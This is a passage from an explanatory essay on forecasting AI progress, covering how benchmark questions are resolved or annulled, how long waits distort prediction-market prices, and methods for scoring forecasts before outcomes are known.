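Software could resolve questions more cheaply. Bosse and colleagues had three AI agents resolve 1,499 questions, and a fourth agent, running on a different model, decided the 131 on which they disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the answers, spending about 13 minutes on each, and found four mistakes, two of which were failures to annul. Without the tie-breaker, the agents would not have annulled any questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. Such a system would probably have accepted OpenAI's 32%.

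### Better wording and what it costs

Many of these disputes would have been easier to settle if the question writers had specified a benchmark version. The rules for Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* called for using the version most comparable to the original if Epoch significantly changed the benchmark. For a question open in June 2026, that would presumably have meant the old version with its wrong answers. Testers have little reason to pay to run new models on problems they know are faulty, so the top score on an old version can stop rising simply because nobody is testing new models on it. A better rule would allow corrections to existing problems but exclude new problems. Forecasters would then have to account for the corrections, and the June update might have moved a score by 30 points.

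Naming the tester in a question settles arguments like the one over o3-mini, but that tester's technical problems can then change the answer. Epoch marked 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's 290 answers on Tiers 1–3 as wrong because the connection to Google's servers kept failing, which could have lowered the model's score by about 3 points. The 2025 survey's answer of 40.7% represents 118 of 290 problems, and three fewer correct answers would have put it in a different range on Manifold. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch's software kept timing out, so staff entered the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that this run scored 31%, against a previous best of 19%. If a question had accepted only Epoch's standard set-up, its answer would have stayed at 19% for the time being.

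Relying on a single source also makes cheating easier. One Polymarket question depended on a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group that tracks the fighting in Ukraine. A few hours before the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket paid out based on the map, the advance disappeared from it, and the institute dismissed a member of staff. There is no sign that anything similar has happened at an AI benchmark, but the people who run one could change how a question resolves with a small edit to the leaderboard.

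Fallback sources help when a site closes or a developer stops publishing, but only if the replacement measures the same thing. Someone who followed OpenAI's advice in February 2026 and named SWE-bench Pro as the fallback for SWE-bench Verified would have ended up with two discredited tests. The market on a 90% FrontierMath score listed Epoch as its main source but also allowed "a consensus of credible reporting", with no rule for cases where the two disagreed.

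Writing a fallback rule for contamination is harder still. The second FrontierMath market let the organisers adjust or disqualify a score if training on the problems had substantially raised it. Under that rule, the organisers of a SWE-bench Verified market would have had to adjust the scores of every model OpenAI examined, by amounts nobody knew. On FrontierMath, suspicion would fall on OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to most of it. Yet GPT-5.2 Pro solved only 18% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see, compared with 50% of those it could not.

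Another approach is to ask about a combined index, so that no single test decides the answer. The Epoch Capabilities Index models a system's expected score on each benchmark roughly as

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the system's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch fits these values for all systems and benchmarks together. The cost is that new results can change the estimate for an old model that nobody has retested.

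Corrections to scores near the top of a benchmark have the largest effect. With $a = 1$, the record score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified puts a system 1.4 units above the benchmark's difficulty. The two estimates of its score on only the sound problems, 89% and 97%, would put it 2.1 and 3.4 units above. The other benchmarks in the index would reduce the effect of this change, but a question with a threshold could still resolve one way on the deadline and the other way after the next update. The question's author has to specify which edition counts and should keep a copy of it.

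### How annulment can bias a record

When none of these remedies works, the organisers annul the question. If they annul questions more often after fast progress, the scored questions will make progress look slower than it was.

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a benchmark score will be above some level on a fixed date, and the true answer is Yes for 60 of them. Fast progress has saturated many of the benchmarks in those 60 questions, so the organisers annul 24 of the Yes questions but only 2 of the 40 No questions, leaving 36 Yes and 38 No. One forecaster gave every question a 70% chance of Yes, and another gave every question 30%.

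| Questions scored | Share resolving Yes | Brier score, 70% forecaster | Brier score, 30% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The 74 not annulled | 49% | 0.295 | 0.285 |

The 70% forecaster was clearly better, but the official record puts her slightly behind. If she understands the pattern in advance, she can improve her expected score under a proper scoring rule by lowering her forecasts to match the questions that will survive. Her published forecasts then understate the progress she expects.

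The size of this bias in practice is unclear. At Metaculus' overall annulment rate of about 8%, it would be small. If 60 of 100 questions would have resolved Yes, and all 8 annulled questions were among those 60, the share of Yes would fall only from 60% to 57%. The annulment rate is probably higher for questions that run for several years, though there seems to be no published count for long-range AI questions. In the AI Digest's 2025 survey, the organisers resolved all five benchmark questions despite the faults in the tests. They annulled one other question because OpenAI dropped the category it covered.

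Fast progress plausibly leads to more annulments, because better models help people find faults in benchmarks. Epoch used AI to review FrontierMath, and OpenAI says its newer models make errors in benchmarks easier to detect. But annulments can also be more common after slow progress. If a question asks whether a score will pass 80% at any time before 2030, fast progress resolves it as Yes before anyone retires the test. The questions still open when the test is retired are the ones where progress was slow.

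Organisers could reduce the damage by publishing every annulled question with the forecasts and the possible answers. Others could then score the forecasts against each answer and check whether the ranking changes. For OSWorld, they would score the forecasts once against 66.3% and once against 72.6%.

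## Long-dated contracts on prediction markets

The traders who bet on FrontierMath and OSWorld scores waited a year or less to be paid. A five-year wait distorts a contract's price even if the benchmark never changes and nobody disputes the resolution.

### How a price becomes a probability

A YES share pays $1 if an event happens, and a NO share pays $1 if it does not. When a trader buys YES at 30 cents, someone else pays 70 cents for NO, and the platform holds the dollar until the contract resolves. If it resolves tomorrow, traders who think the probability is above 30% expect to profit from YES, and those who think it is lower expect to profit from NO. Their trading moves the price towards a rough average of their beliefs, which is why commentators quote 30 cents as a 30% chance.

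Now take an event with a true chance of 3% of happening within five years, and traders who can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar invested elsewhere grows to 1.05⁵, or $1.276. A NO share has an expected payout of 97 cents in five years, so today it is worth

$$\frac{0.97}{1.276} = 0.76$$

With NO at 76 cents, YES costs 24 cents. Pushing YES lower with new money would mean paying more than 76 cents for NO, and nobody gains by doing that. A newspaper could therefore report a 24% chance of an event that every trader thinks is 3% likely.

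The price doesn't have to be that high. A YES share is worth only 0.03/1.276, or 2.4 cents, so if everyone agrees on 3%, no one has a reason to put new money into either side at any price between 2.4 and 24 cents. For an event with probability $q$ and money that grows by a factor $G$ elsewhere, this range runs from $q/G$ to $1-(1-q)/G$. Its width is always $1-1/G$, which at 5% a year is 21.6 cents over five years and 4.8 cents over one. For a 50% event, the five-year range is centred on the event's probability, from 39 to 61 cents. It lies almost entirely above the probability for a 3% event and almost entirely below it for a 97% event, so a long wait for the payout tends to push prices towards 50 cents.

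The sums involved help explain why a low price can drift up through the gap. If enthusiasts want to put $10,000 into YES at 10 cents, someone else has to put $90,000 into NO. That person can expect to gain $7,000 over five years, but the same money would earn about $24,900 at 5% interest. Sensible traders decline the offer, so the enthusiasts have to bid more.

Traders can sell before the end, but this doesn't remove the problem. If the chance of the event stays at 3%, NO becomes attractive when YES costs 24 cents with five years left, or 12 cents with two years left. A trader who buys NO at 76 cents and sells it at 88 cents three years later again earns 5% a year. Selling early earns more than that only if other traders correct the price sooner. Someone watching YES fall from 24 to 12 cents may also think the event has become less likely, although nobody has changed their estimate.

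### Evidence from real markets

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, tested calibration using about 513,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early prediction market. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007 and covered sport, politics and other events. Many were linked, such as those on rival candidates in one election, so Page and Clemen grouped them into 597 competitions and drew ten prices from each. This kept a few heavily traded elections from dominating the result.

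Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time, so these prices were too close to 50 cents. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. This bias was stronger in prices recorded more than 100 days before a contract ended than in later ones, and the effect of time remained after Page and Clemen controlled for the type of event.

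Page and Clemen's model explains the direction of the bias better than its shape. It implies that when savings accounts pay 5%, nobody should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract with a year to run. Traders did pay more, and prices very close to 0 and 100 cents were fairly well calibrated. Page and Clemen suspect that some of these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. The markets lasted 205 days on average and 649 at most, so applying the results to a five-year contract is an extrapolation.

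Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, estimated the discount directly on Polymarket, where traders bet with cryptocurrency. Their example is a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. NO traded at about 96 cents for months, which seems to imply a 4% chance of the Second Coming, but that price also offered a profit of about 4.2% to anyone who held NO until the contract resolved.

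They selected markets in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven days. For each length of wait, they treated the outcomes with the highest prices as nearly certain and calculated the yearly return from buying at those prices. The average return was 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9%, depending on how strictly they defined "highest". If those rates applied over five years, the YES price in the example above could stay at 17, 22 or 30 cents.

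Contracts priced at 90 cents or more were underpriced on average, and the underpricing grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days of waiting. Adjusting prices for the estimated discount removed between 48% and 88% of that growth. The lower figure is safer because it comes from the strictest definition, which leaves the least room for doubt about the outcome. Gebele and Matthes also excluded markets in which a strong favourite later collapsed. Favourites have more time to collapse in longer contracts, so the exclusion probably makes the remaining long-dated favourites look more underpriced than they were.

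Correcting for the discount does little to improve overall accuracy. Contracts with more than 180 days left had an average Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.032 for those within 30 days of settlement, and the correction improved the longer group's score by only 0.6%. Most of the longer group's extra error came from the difficulty of predicting distant events.

A third study, *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), analysed about 314,000 Kalshi prices, all from the last ten days before a market closed. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. These results are not evidence about the effect of waiting, because tying up money for ten days at 5% a year costs a trader only about 0.1%.

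Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern in a model where traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% of its price on average, though this is only 2 cents. A cheap contract on a distant AI milestone could be overpriced by a few cents for this reason, plus whatever the long wait adds.

### A simulation with language-model traders

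In real markets, the cost of waiting cannot be separated from the lack of information about distant events. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) separates the two by using copies of GPT-5.2 as traders. Each market had ten agents with $10,000 each. Every agent saw 200 random draws from an event with a true probability of 5% or 95%, then traded for ten rounds. The agents could also put money into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10%.

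The event resolved after either four days or two years, and in half the markets the platform paid interest on positions at the safe rate. Maresca ran each combination 100 times. The table shows averages after the final round.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of price from true probability | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
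| Share of wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait removed most of the money from the market but added only 0.72 points to the pricing error, compared with the roughly 6 points predicted by an extension of an earlier economic model. Interest reduced the error by 0.60 points, or 83% of the increase, with a 95% interval of very roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points. The reduction was not statistically significant when Maresca averaged the error over all ten rounds. The effect on participation was much clearer.

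Maresca suggests that earlier research may have overstated the pricing problem, but the simulation was a weak test of it. Each agent had 200 draws, so estimates were typically within a percentage point or two of the true probability. The price started near that probability and stayed close because few agents were optimistic enough to push it away. At a true probability of 5%, traders who knew the truth would have had no reason to trade at any price between about 4.6 and 12 cents.

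The comparison with Page and Clemen is also doubtful. Maresca cites biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points in their data for contracts with over 100 days left. The 4.7 matches their result for contracts at 20 cents across all horizons, and the 10.9 appears to be the percentage of political contracts at 20 cents that won, which is not a bias. The bias in their data is also smaller near 0 and 100 cents, where Maresca set the true probabilities.

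A simulation like this can show whether an incentive works as the theory describes when traders have equal information, and it also reveals what the traders believed. In the two-year markets without interest, prices were further from the agents' own average estimate, so the agents knew about some of the mispricing and left it uncorrected. But the 400 runs are repeated measurements of one model under one set of instructions, so they make the estimate of GPT-5.2's behaviour more precise without showing how large the effect would be among people. Maresca also dropped cautious agents after a pilot because they rarely traded, and cautious people may be common among potential traders.

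### Interest, rewards and loans

Paying interest on open positions is the most direct remedy. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024, at 4.05% a year on both cash and positions. It has since listed a rate of 3.5%, which it can change at any time. The next table applies the 3.5% rate to the five-year event with a true chance of 3%. It shows the YES price below which nobody gains by buying NO, assuming the platform pays interest on the position's market value and the rate stays the same.

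| Return available elsewhere | No interest | 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 18 cents | 3 cents |
| 5% | 24 cents | 10 cents |
| 10% | 40 cents | 28 cents |
| 20% | 61 cents | 54 cents |

Interest solves the problem for traders whose best alternative is a savings account, but it does little for those who can earn 20% elsewhere. The 10% that investors may expect from stocks is partly a reward for risk, so it may be too high a benchmark for a nearly certain NO share, which carries little risk apart from the chance that the platform fails or resolves the question wrongly. An investor who already owns bonds could swap some of them for NO shares and accept roughly the safe rate.

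A skilled trader with limited money gives up other profitable trades when she locks her money in a long-dated contract. If she makes 2% on an average trade, five trades in a row earn her more than 10%. Page and Clemen offer this as one reason why the bias persisted on Intrade, even though it paid bank interest on balances above $20,000. The people best able to correct a long-dated price therefore tend to have the most profitable other uses for their money.

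Interest on market value is also less dependable than interest on a deposit. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents. She then earns interest on $250, not on the $500 she paid, and she can still lose her whole stake when the contracts resolve.

Polymarket pays rewards on selected markets only. According to Digital Money Box's *Polymarket Lures Bettors With Highest 4% Yield Amid Kalshi's Weekly Volume Surge*, the 4% rate covered a set of political and geopolitical questions, such as the 2028 US presidential race. Gebele and Matthes point out that this could backfire, because a trader who holds both YES and NO in a rewarded market collects the reward without taking any risk on the event, and so may demand a higher return before putting money into an unrewarded market. They do not yet see this effect clearly in the data.

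They do find that Kalshi's near-certain contracts trade closer to $1 than Polymarket's, and that their prices vary less with the time left until resolution. Kalshi's interest payments should have this effect, but the two platforms also differ in their users, fees and questions. Better evidence will take time, because when Maresca wrote in early 2026, no market with a horizon of more than a year and a half had both opened and resolved since Kalshi introduced interest.

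On questions with several possible answers, Polymarket lets traders take out some of their money early instead of paying interest on it. Suppose the question is which of three companies will have the best AI model. A trader who holds NO on companies A and B is certain to receive at least $1, because A and B cannot both win, and she receives a second dollar only if C wins. Polymarket lets her exchange the two shares for $1 now and a YES share in C. If there are eight companies and seven are almost certain to lose, this exchange divides the discount on their NO shares by seven. Over five years at 5% a year, each NO share would be worth about 97 cents instead of 78. Gebele and Matthes found that prices in these markets stayed closer to $1, especially when there were more possible answers. The method cannot help with a yes/no question about a benchmark.

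Manifold has tried loans of mana, its play money. According to *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, a blog post that argues for interest instead, each day Manifold lends a trader 1% of the part of her stake that is still locked up, and she repays the total at resolution. The post considers a fair 100-mana bet that lasts a week, made by someone who values mana 1% less for each day of delay. The bet is worth −6.8 mana to her without loans, −6.6 with loans, and −0.07 with interest of 1% a day. Loans only change the timing of payments, so a fair bet always remains slightly unattractive to anyone impatient.

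This is correct, but a one-week bet is the wrong test for long-dated markets. Someone who discounts by 1% a day values 100 mana a year from now at less than 3. The loans return 97% of a trader's stake within the first year of a five-year bet. If she discounts by 5% a year, they would lower the YES price in the earlier example from 24 cents to about 5, a bigger improvement than Kalshi's interest achieves. Repayment is the harder problem, because a trader who loses the bet still owes the loan. A play-money site can tolerate bad debts that a real exchange would have to recover from its customers.

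### Bets on events that change the value of money

Contracts on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, have another bias. A YES share pays only if the event happens, and a dollar may be worth much less to the shareholder then, because they might already be rich from economic growth or might not be alive to spend it.

Let $q$ be a trader's probability for the event and $w$ the value to her of a dollar if it happens, relative to a dollar if it doesn't. Leaving the wait aside, the price at which she is indifferent between YES and NO is

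$$p = \frac{qw}{qw + (1-q)}$$

A trader who gives an event a 30% chance, and thinks a dollar would be worth a fifth as much to her if it happens as if it doesn't, would pay only 8 cents for YES. If she instead expects AI to take her job and leave her short of money, a dollar might be worth three times as much to her, and she would pay up to 56 cents as a kind of insurance. A trader who thinks the event would kill everyone has no selfish reason to buy YES at any price.

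For a contract on an unlikely event, the wait for payout tends to push the price up, while the event's effect on what a dollar can buy often pushes it down. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel, and even a perfect interest rate would leave the second in place. People who expect rapid AI progress can also buy shares in chip makers, which may pay off under the same conditions without a fixed deadline, so they may need an especially good price to tie up money in a contract. The second bias is much smaller for a question about a benchmark score, since a few extra points on FrontierMath hardly change what a dollar can buy.

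### The AI contracts on offer

Most benchmark contracts have been short-dated. The contract on a 90% FrontierMath score covered only 2025. It attracted $155,000 in trading, while the median contract in the Kalshi study attracted about $9,000 from both sides together, so a benchmark question can draw a respectable amount of money when it resolves soon. Manifold's play-money markets on FrontierMath, OSWorld and METR's time horizon each concerned the end of the current year. A market on the best model at a given date can use Polymarket's exchange of NO shares, which makes it the type of AI question best suited to a long-dated contract.

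Kalshi also offers contracts on the hourly price of renting a graphics chip. Quantcha's *The Options Story for Prediction Markets Just Snapped Into Focus*, a commentary by an options specialist, explains that they settle on the Ornn index of rental prices and cover many price thresholds and several dates. Together, the contract prices imply a probability distribution for each date. If YES costs 40 cents for "above $5.00" and 30 cents for "above $5.50", traders see about a 10% chance of a price between the two. Averaging the possible prices, weighted by their probabilities, gives the expected price for each date.

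Unlike benchmark contracts, contracts on chip rental prices could attract traders willing to hold them for years to reduce their risk. A company that rents chips loses money when prices rise, and a data-centre owner loses when they fall, so both might trade without expecting to outguess anyone. At distant dates, however, because traders must wait years to be paid, contracts on unlikely thresholds are too expensive and those on likely ones too cheap, which makes the range of future rental prices look wider than traders believe it is. Rental prices also measure how scarce chips are, not how many operations developers use.

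Kalshi has said it plans perpetual futures on the same prices, which would track the index with no end date. Futures require less money up front. In an example from Kalshi's *How margin works*, a trader gets $1,000 of exposure to Bitcoin for a $200 deposit, which earns about 3.25% interest a year. But the trader has to cover losses as they occur, and a temporary price move can force her out of a position that would eventually have made money. A contract with no end date also gives no probability for any particular year.

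So far, no good evidence shows that any multi-year AI contract trades enough to add information to expert panels' forecasts. Kalshi's forward curves for chip prices were new when Quantcha described them, so they had little history to judge. Quantcha finds very little volume in most of Polymarket's long-term markets and attributes this to a lack of interest, though that is one commentator's impression rather than a count. None of the four studies reports separate results for AI contracts.

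The price of a shorter contract that pays interest would be much easier to interpret as a probability, provided enough people traded it. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a YES price of 24 cents on a five-year contract without interest could reflect a shared estimate anywhere from 3% to 31%. On a two-year contract that pays 3.5% a year, the range at the same price is only 22% to 25%.

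## Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Interest makes a long wait cheaper, but forecasters still don't learn how accurate they were until the question resolves. Researchers have proposed several ways to score forecasts sooner. Most of these methods replace the missing outcome with something already available, such as other people's forecasts, so the scores can only be as good as the substitute.

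### Predicting other people's forecasts

In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters with strong track records into separate groups and reward each person for predicting another group's median forecast. The organisers can calculate the scores as soon as everyone has answered. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for questions that nobody can ever resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented, and for questions that take decades to resolve.

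If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, her best guess at their median should be close to her best guess at the truth. But rewarding people for matching others' answers can support lazy answers too. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. A careless guess is zero, a quick search gives 100 million and serious modelling gives 500 million. All three could settle on any of these numbers, because anyone who changed her answer alone would lose the prize.

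Karger and colleagues rule out the low-effort solutions by assuming that one person always does the serious work and that the others know it. The only winning answer is then 500 million. They also assume that everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer. This is a strong assumption for AI, where well-informed people disagree by decades about when machines will match human workers.

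They also give a more general model, in which a forecaster's satisfaction is

$$U = -\alpha(f-\theta)^2 - \pi(f-\bar f)^2 - C(e)$$

Here $f$ is her forecast, $\theta$ is the true value and $\bar f$ is the average of everyone's forecasts. She cares about the truth to degree $\alpha$, the prize for matching the others has size $\pi$, and effort $e$ costs her $C(e)$. Her research gives her the true value plus a random error with variance $1/e$. Since these errors are independent and centred on zero, they cancel out across many forecasters, so $\bar f$ equals $\theta$ and she does best by reporting what she found. If each unit of effort costs $c$, her best level of effort is

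$$e = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha+\pi}{c}}$$

With $\alpha$ and $c$ both equal to 1, adding a prize of 3 doubles her effort and halves the variance of her error.

The model assumes that forecasters have no shared expectation before they do their research. Suppose instead that everyone initially expects a benchmark record of 50%, and one forecaster's research points to 70%. She trusts the two equally, so she believes 60%. But she expects the others to pull their own findings back towards 50% as well, which makes her guess at their average lower than 60%. They reason about her in the same way. If $k$ is the weight she would honestly give her research and $w$ is the share of her reward that depends on matching, the forecasts settle at a weight of

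$$\frac{(1-w)k}{1-wk}$$

With $k = 0.5$, she reports 56.7% when matching accounts for half her reward and 51.8% when it accounts for nine-tenths. If only matching counts, she reports 50% and her research has no effect on her forecast. Karger and colleagues cite Waggoner and Chen's earlier result that a similar game draws out only what forecasters know in common.

Karger and colleagues note that under this method, a forecaster who thinks the other group is biased gains by copying the bias, so they recommend recruiting people known to be well calibrated. A forecaster with private information gains by ignoring it, so they also recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. However, the team's median moves only if many members find the article convincing.

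Organisers can discourage laziness by requiring visible contributions to discussions and giving prizes for well-argued explanations. Friends on different teams could still agree on their answers in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest hiding who is on which team, monitoring people's reasoning and using more than two teams. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* doubts that this would stop a dedicated cheater, but notes that most tournaments function despite being open to cheating.

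### What the experiments found

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that would resolve within four weeks, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, and 1,284 people remained after exclusions for reasons such as failing attention checks or rushing. One group competed for $100 prizes on accuracy, measured by what the researchers called a Brier score. Another competed for the same prizes by predicting the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and a control group could win them only by lottery.

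The table shows each group's median error, on a scale where the control group's mean is zero and lower is better. The last column uses all five percentiles that participants gave for each question.

| Group | Central forecasts | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| No accuracy incentive | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecaster panel | −0.87 | −0.82 |

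On central forecasts, the reciprocal and Brier scoring groups both did better than the control group, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Given the standard errors, though, Brier scoring could be better by about 0.15, which is most of its 0.19 improvement over no incentive, so the result doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good.

Brier scoring did better on the measure that used all five percentiles (p = 0.03), but that measure rewards narrow ranges because it adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the result. In the researchers' example, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 75, for a total of 1,125. If she had entered 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, her total would have been 135 with the same central forecast. The Brier group's typical range, from the lowest percentile to the highest, was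 narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two. Some of the Brier group's advantage may therefore come from narrower ranges rather than better forecasts.

A more important limitation is that the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes due within weeks, so participants could assume that the panel was trying to be right. If two panels predict each other's forecasts for 2050, neither is rewarded for matching real outcomes. The experiment shows that people can forecast well by predicting a panel that has its own reason to be accurate, but the method has to work when the panel has no such reason.

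In a second study, two panels' forecasts did predict each other. Each panel had about a dozen experienced forecasters, who estimated US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 and how 13 policies would have changed them. The panels ranked the policies' effects on 2020 deaths similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual numbers were nearly 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in 2021 by late September. Agreement between the panels was therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Astral Codex Ten points out that forecasters could also produce plausible rankings by finding the best published study and repeating its results.

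Of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards, seven said that what they reported sometimes differed from their exact belief, by about 15% on average. That is a fairly small distortion, but these forecasters were chosen for their seriousness and the exercise lasted two weeks.

### The cost of disagreeing with the panel

The Olympiad question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how reciprocal scoring could affect an unusual forecast about AI. Suppose the organisers had made it a yes/no question about whether AI would win gold by 2025, and had immediately scored each forecast by its squared distance from the superforecasters' 2.3%. AI systems did win gold by then. The table's middle row uses the AI experts' forecast, and the bottom row uses an imaginary forecaster's.

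| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Penalty against the panel | Brier score after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0 | 0.95 |
| 8.6% | 0.004 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.142 | 0.36 |

The forecaster who said 40% would have had the worst score for three years and then the best. If she had known what the panel was likely to say, she would probably have entered about 2%, and nobody would have known she disagreed.

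Organisers can avoid this loss by asking for both numbers. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend a method they call shadowing, which pairs every slow question with a second one about the other team's median. The forecaster could then enter 40% as her own view and 3% as her prediction of the panel's median. This keeps her disagreement on record, but her immediate reward still depends only on the 3%. That reward measures how well she predicts other people's views on AI, and people who do this well may be no better than average at forecasting AI itself.

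Karger and colleagues call scores based on other people's opinions a "silver standard" and advise caution. They would trust such a score only if it demonstrably reduced noise or bias, or helped predict real outcomes. For AI questions, this means checking the scores once the outcomes are known.

### Proxies for the outcome

Proxy scoring uses an estimate of the probability in place of the missing Yes or No. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, developed a version of the Brier score that works this way. For a forecast $p$ and a proxy $\hat y$ between 0 and 1, the simplest form is

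$$(p-\hat y)^2$$

The proxy could be the average of other forecasters' probabilities. It has to be unbiased, meaning that it is right on average even if it is too high on some questions and too low on others. If the true probability is $q$, the proxy's errors have variance $v$, and those errors are unrelated to the person's forecast, her expected score is

$$(p-q)^2 + v$$

Everyone's score contains the same $v$, so the person closest to the true probability still does best on average.

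A good proxy can rank forecasters with fewer questions than outcomes can, because a single Yes or No depends so much on luck. Suppose the true probability on every question is 60%, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 80%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.04 per question on average, but luck typically shifts the difference on one question by 0.20. The average lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 96 independent questions. With an unbiased proxy that is typically off by 10 percentage points, it takes about four. This fits with Witkowski and colleagues' finding, from a large geopolitical tournament, that proxy scores were competitive with ordinary ones when there were few questions.

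If the proxy is biased, the same calculation identifies the wrong forecaster just as quickly. For example, if the proxy is 20 percentage points too low on average, a forecaster who believes the probability is 60% gets her best expected score by reporting 40%. Both the experts and the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI progress, so neither group's average looks like a safe proxy for similar questions.

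Surrogate scoring allows for a biased substitute if organisers know how often it is wrong. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start from a noisy Yes or No. Let $a$ be the chance that it shows No when the truth is Yes, and $b$ the chance that it shows Yes when the truth is No. If $B_Y$ and $B_N$ are the Brier scores that a forecast would get after a true Yes and a true No, the surrogate scores are

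$$\text{after a noisy Yes: } \frac{(1-b)B_Y-aB_N}{1-a-b}$$

$$\text{after a noisy No: } \frac{(1-a)B_N-bB_Y}{1-a-b}$$

Suppose the noisy answer is a published estimate of whether a model passed a compute threshold. The estimate misses 20% of the models that passed and wrongly includes 10% of those that didn't. A forecast of 80% gets −0.13 after a noisy Yes and 0.73 after a noisy No. If the model really did pass, the estimate shows Yes 80% of the time, and the average score is

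$$0.8\times(-0.13)+0.2\times0.73 = 0.04$$

This is the Brier score she would have received if everyone had known the truth. The inputs are rounded. If the model did not pass, her average is 0.64, which is also correct.

The correction removes the bias but adds noise. If the estimate were wrong 40% of the time, whether the true answer was yes or no, the same forecast would score either −1.16 or 1.84. The score would still be right on average, but organisers would need many questions before they could rely on that average.

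When nobody knows the error rates, Liu and Chen estimate them from how often forecasters agree. They use each person's probability to draw a random Yes or No, then compare reports from different people on the same question. Let $s$ be the share of questions whose true answer is Yes. The chances that one, two or three randomly chosen reports all show Yes are

$$q_1=s(1-a)+(1-s)b$$
$$q_2=s(1-a)^2+(1-s)b^2$$
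$$q_3=s(1-a)^3+(1-s)b^3$$

Organisers can count $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ without knowing any true answers, and then solve for the three unknowns. They also need to know whether more than half of the true answers are Yes. Otherwise, they couldn't distinguish accurate forecasters from forecasters who always reported the opposite of what they found.

The method requires forecasters to make independent mistakes, given the true answer, and to have the same error rates across questions. When forecasters share mistakes, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. In one of Liu and Chen's tests, on general knowledge, participants wrongly answered 49% of the questions whose answer was Yes and 45% of those whose answer was No. The method estimated these rates at 35% and 31%. It did better on one set of questions about art prices, where it correctly detected that participants were usually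 wrong about one kind of answer. It estimated their error rate at 57%, and the true rate was 61%.

Liu and Chen also used data from a forecasting competition with over 1,000 people and 100 geopolitical events. Scores calculated without the answers were close to the real Brier scores. *Replication Markets*, a 2020 paper on forecasting which scientific claims hold up, suggested giving more weight to people with better surrogate scores. It also compared surrogate and Brier scores on art prices, where researchers could check the answers. None of this tests the method on questions where nearly everyone makes the same mistake, as forecasters did on MATH in 2021.

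### Markets that settle on a forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses a later forecast as a substitute for the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report their own. The market has a small fixed chance of ending after each report, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The last forecast should be the best informed, because the person making it has seen everyone else's and has some information of her own.

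If the final forecast is $r$, someone who moved the market's forecast from $p_0$ to $p_1$ receives

$$r\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

Moving the forecast from 30% to 50% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 60% and loses 0.08 if it is 30%. A group that just repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, which is an improvement on reciprocal scoring, where everyone can score well by giving the same lazy answer.

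A forecaster could still try to mislead the people who come after her. To prevent this, organisers pay the last $k$ forecasters a flat fee and score the others only against a forecast made at least $k$ steps later. By then, other people's information should have outweighed her influence.

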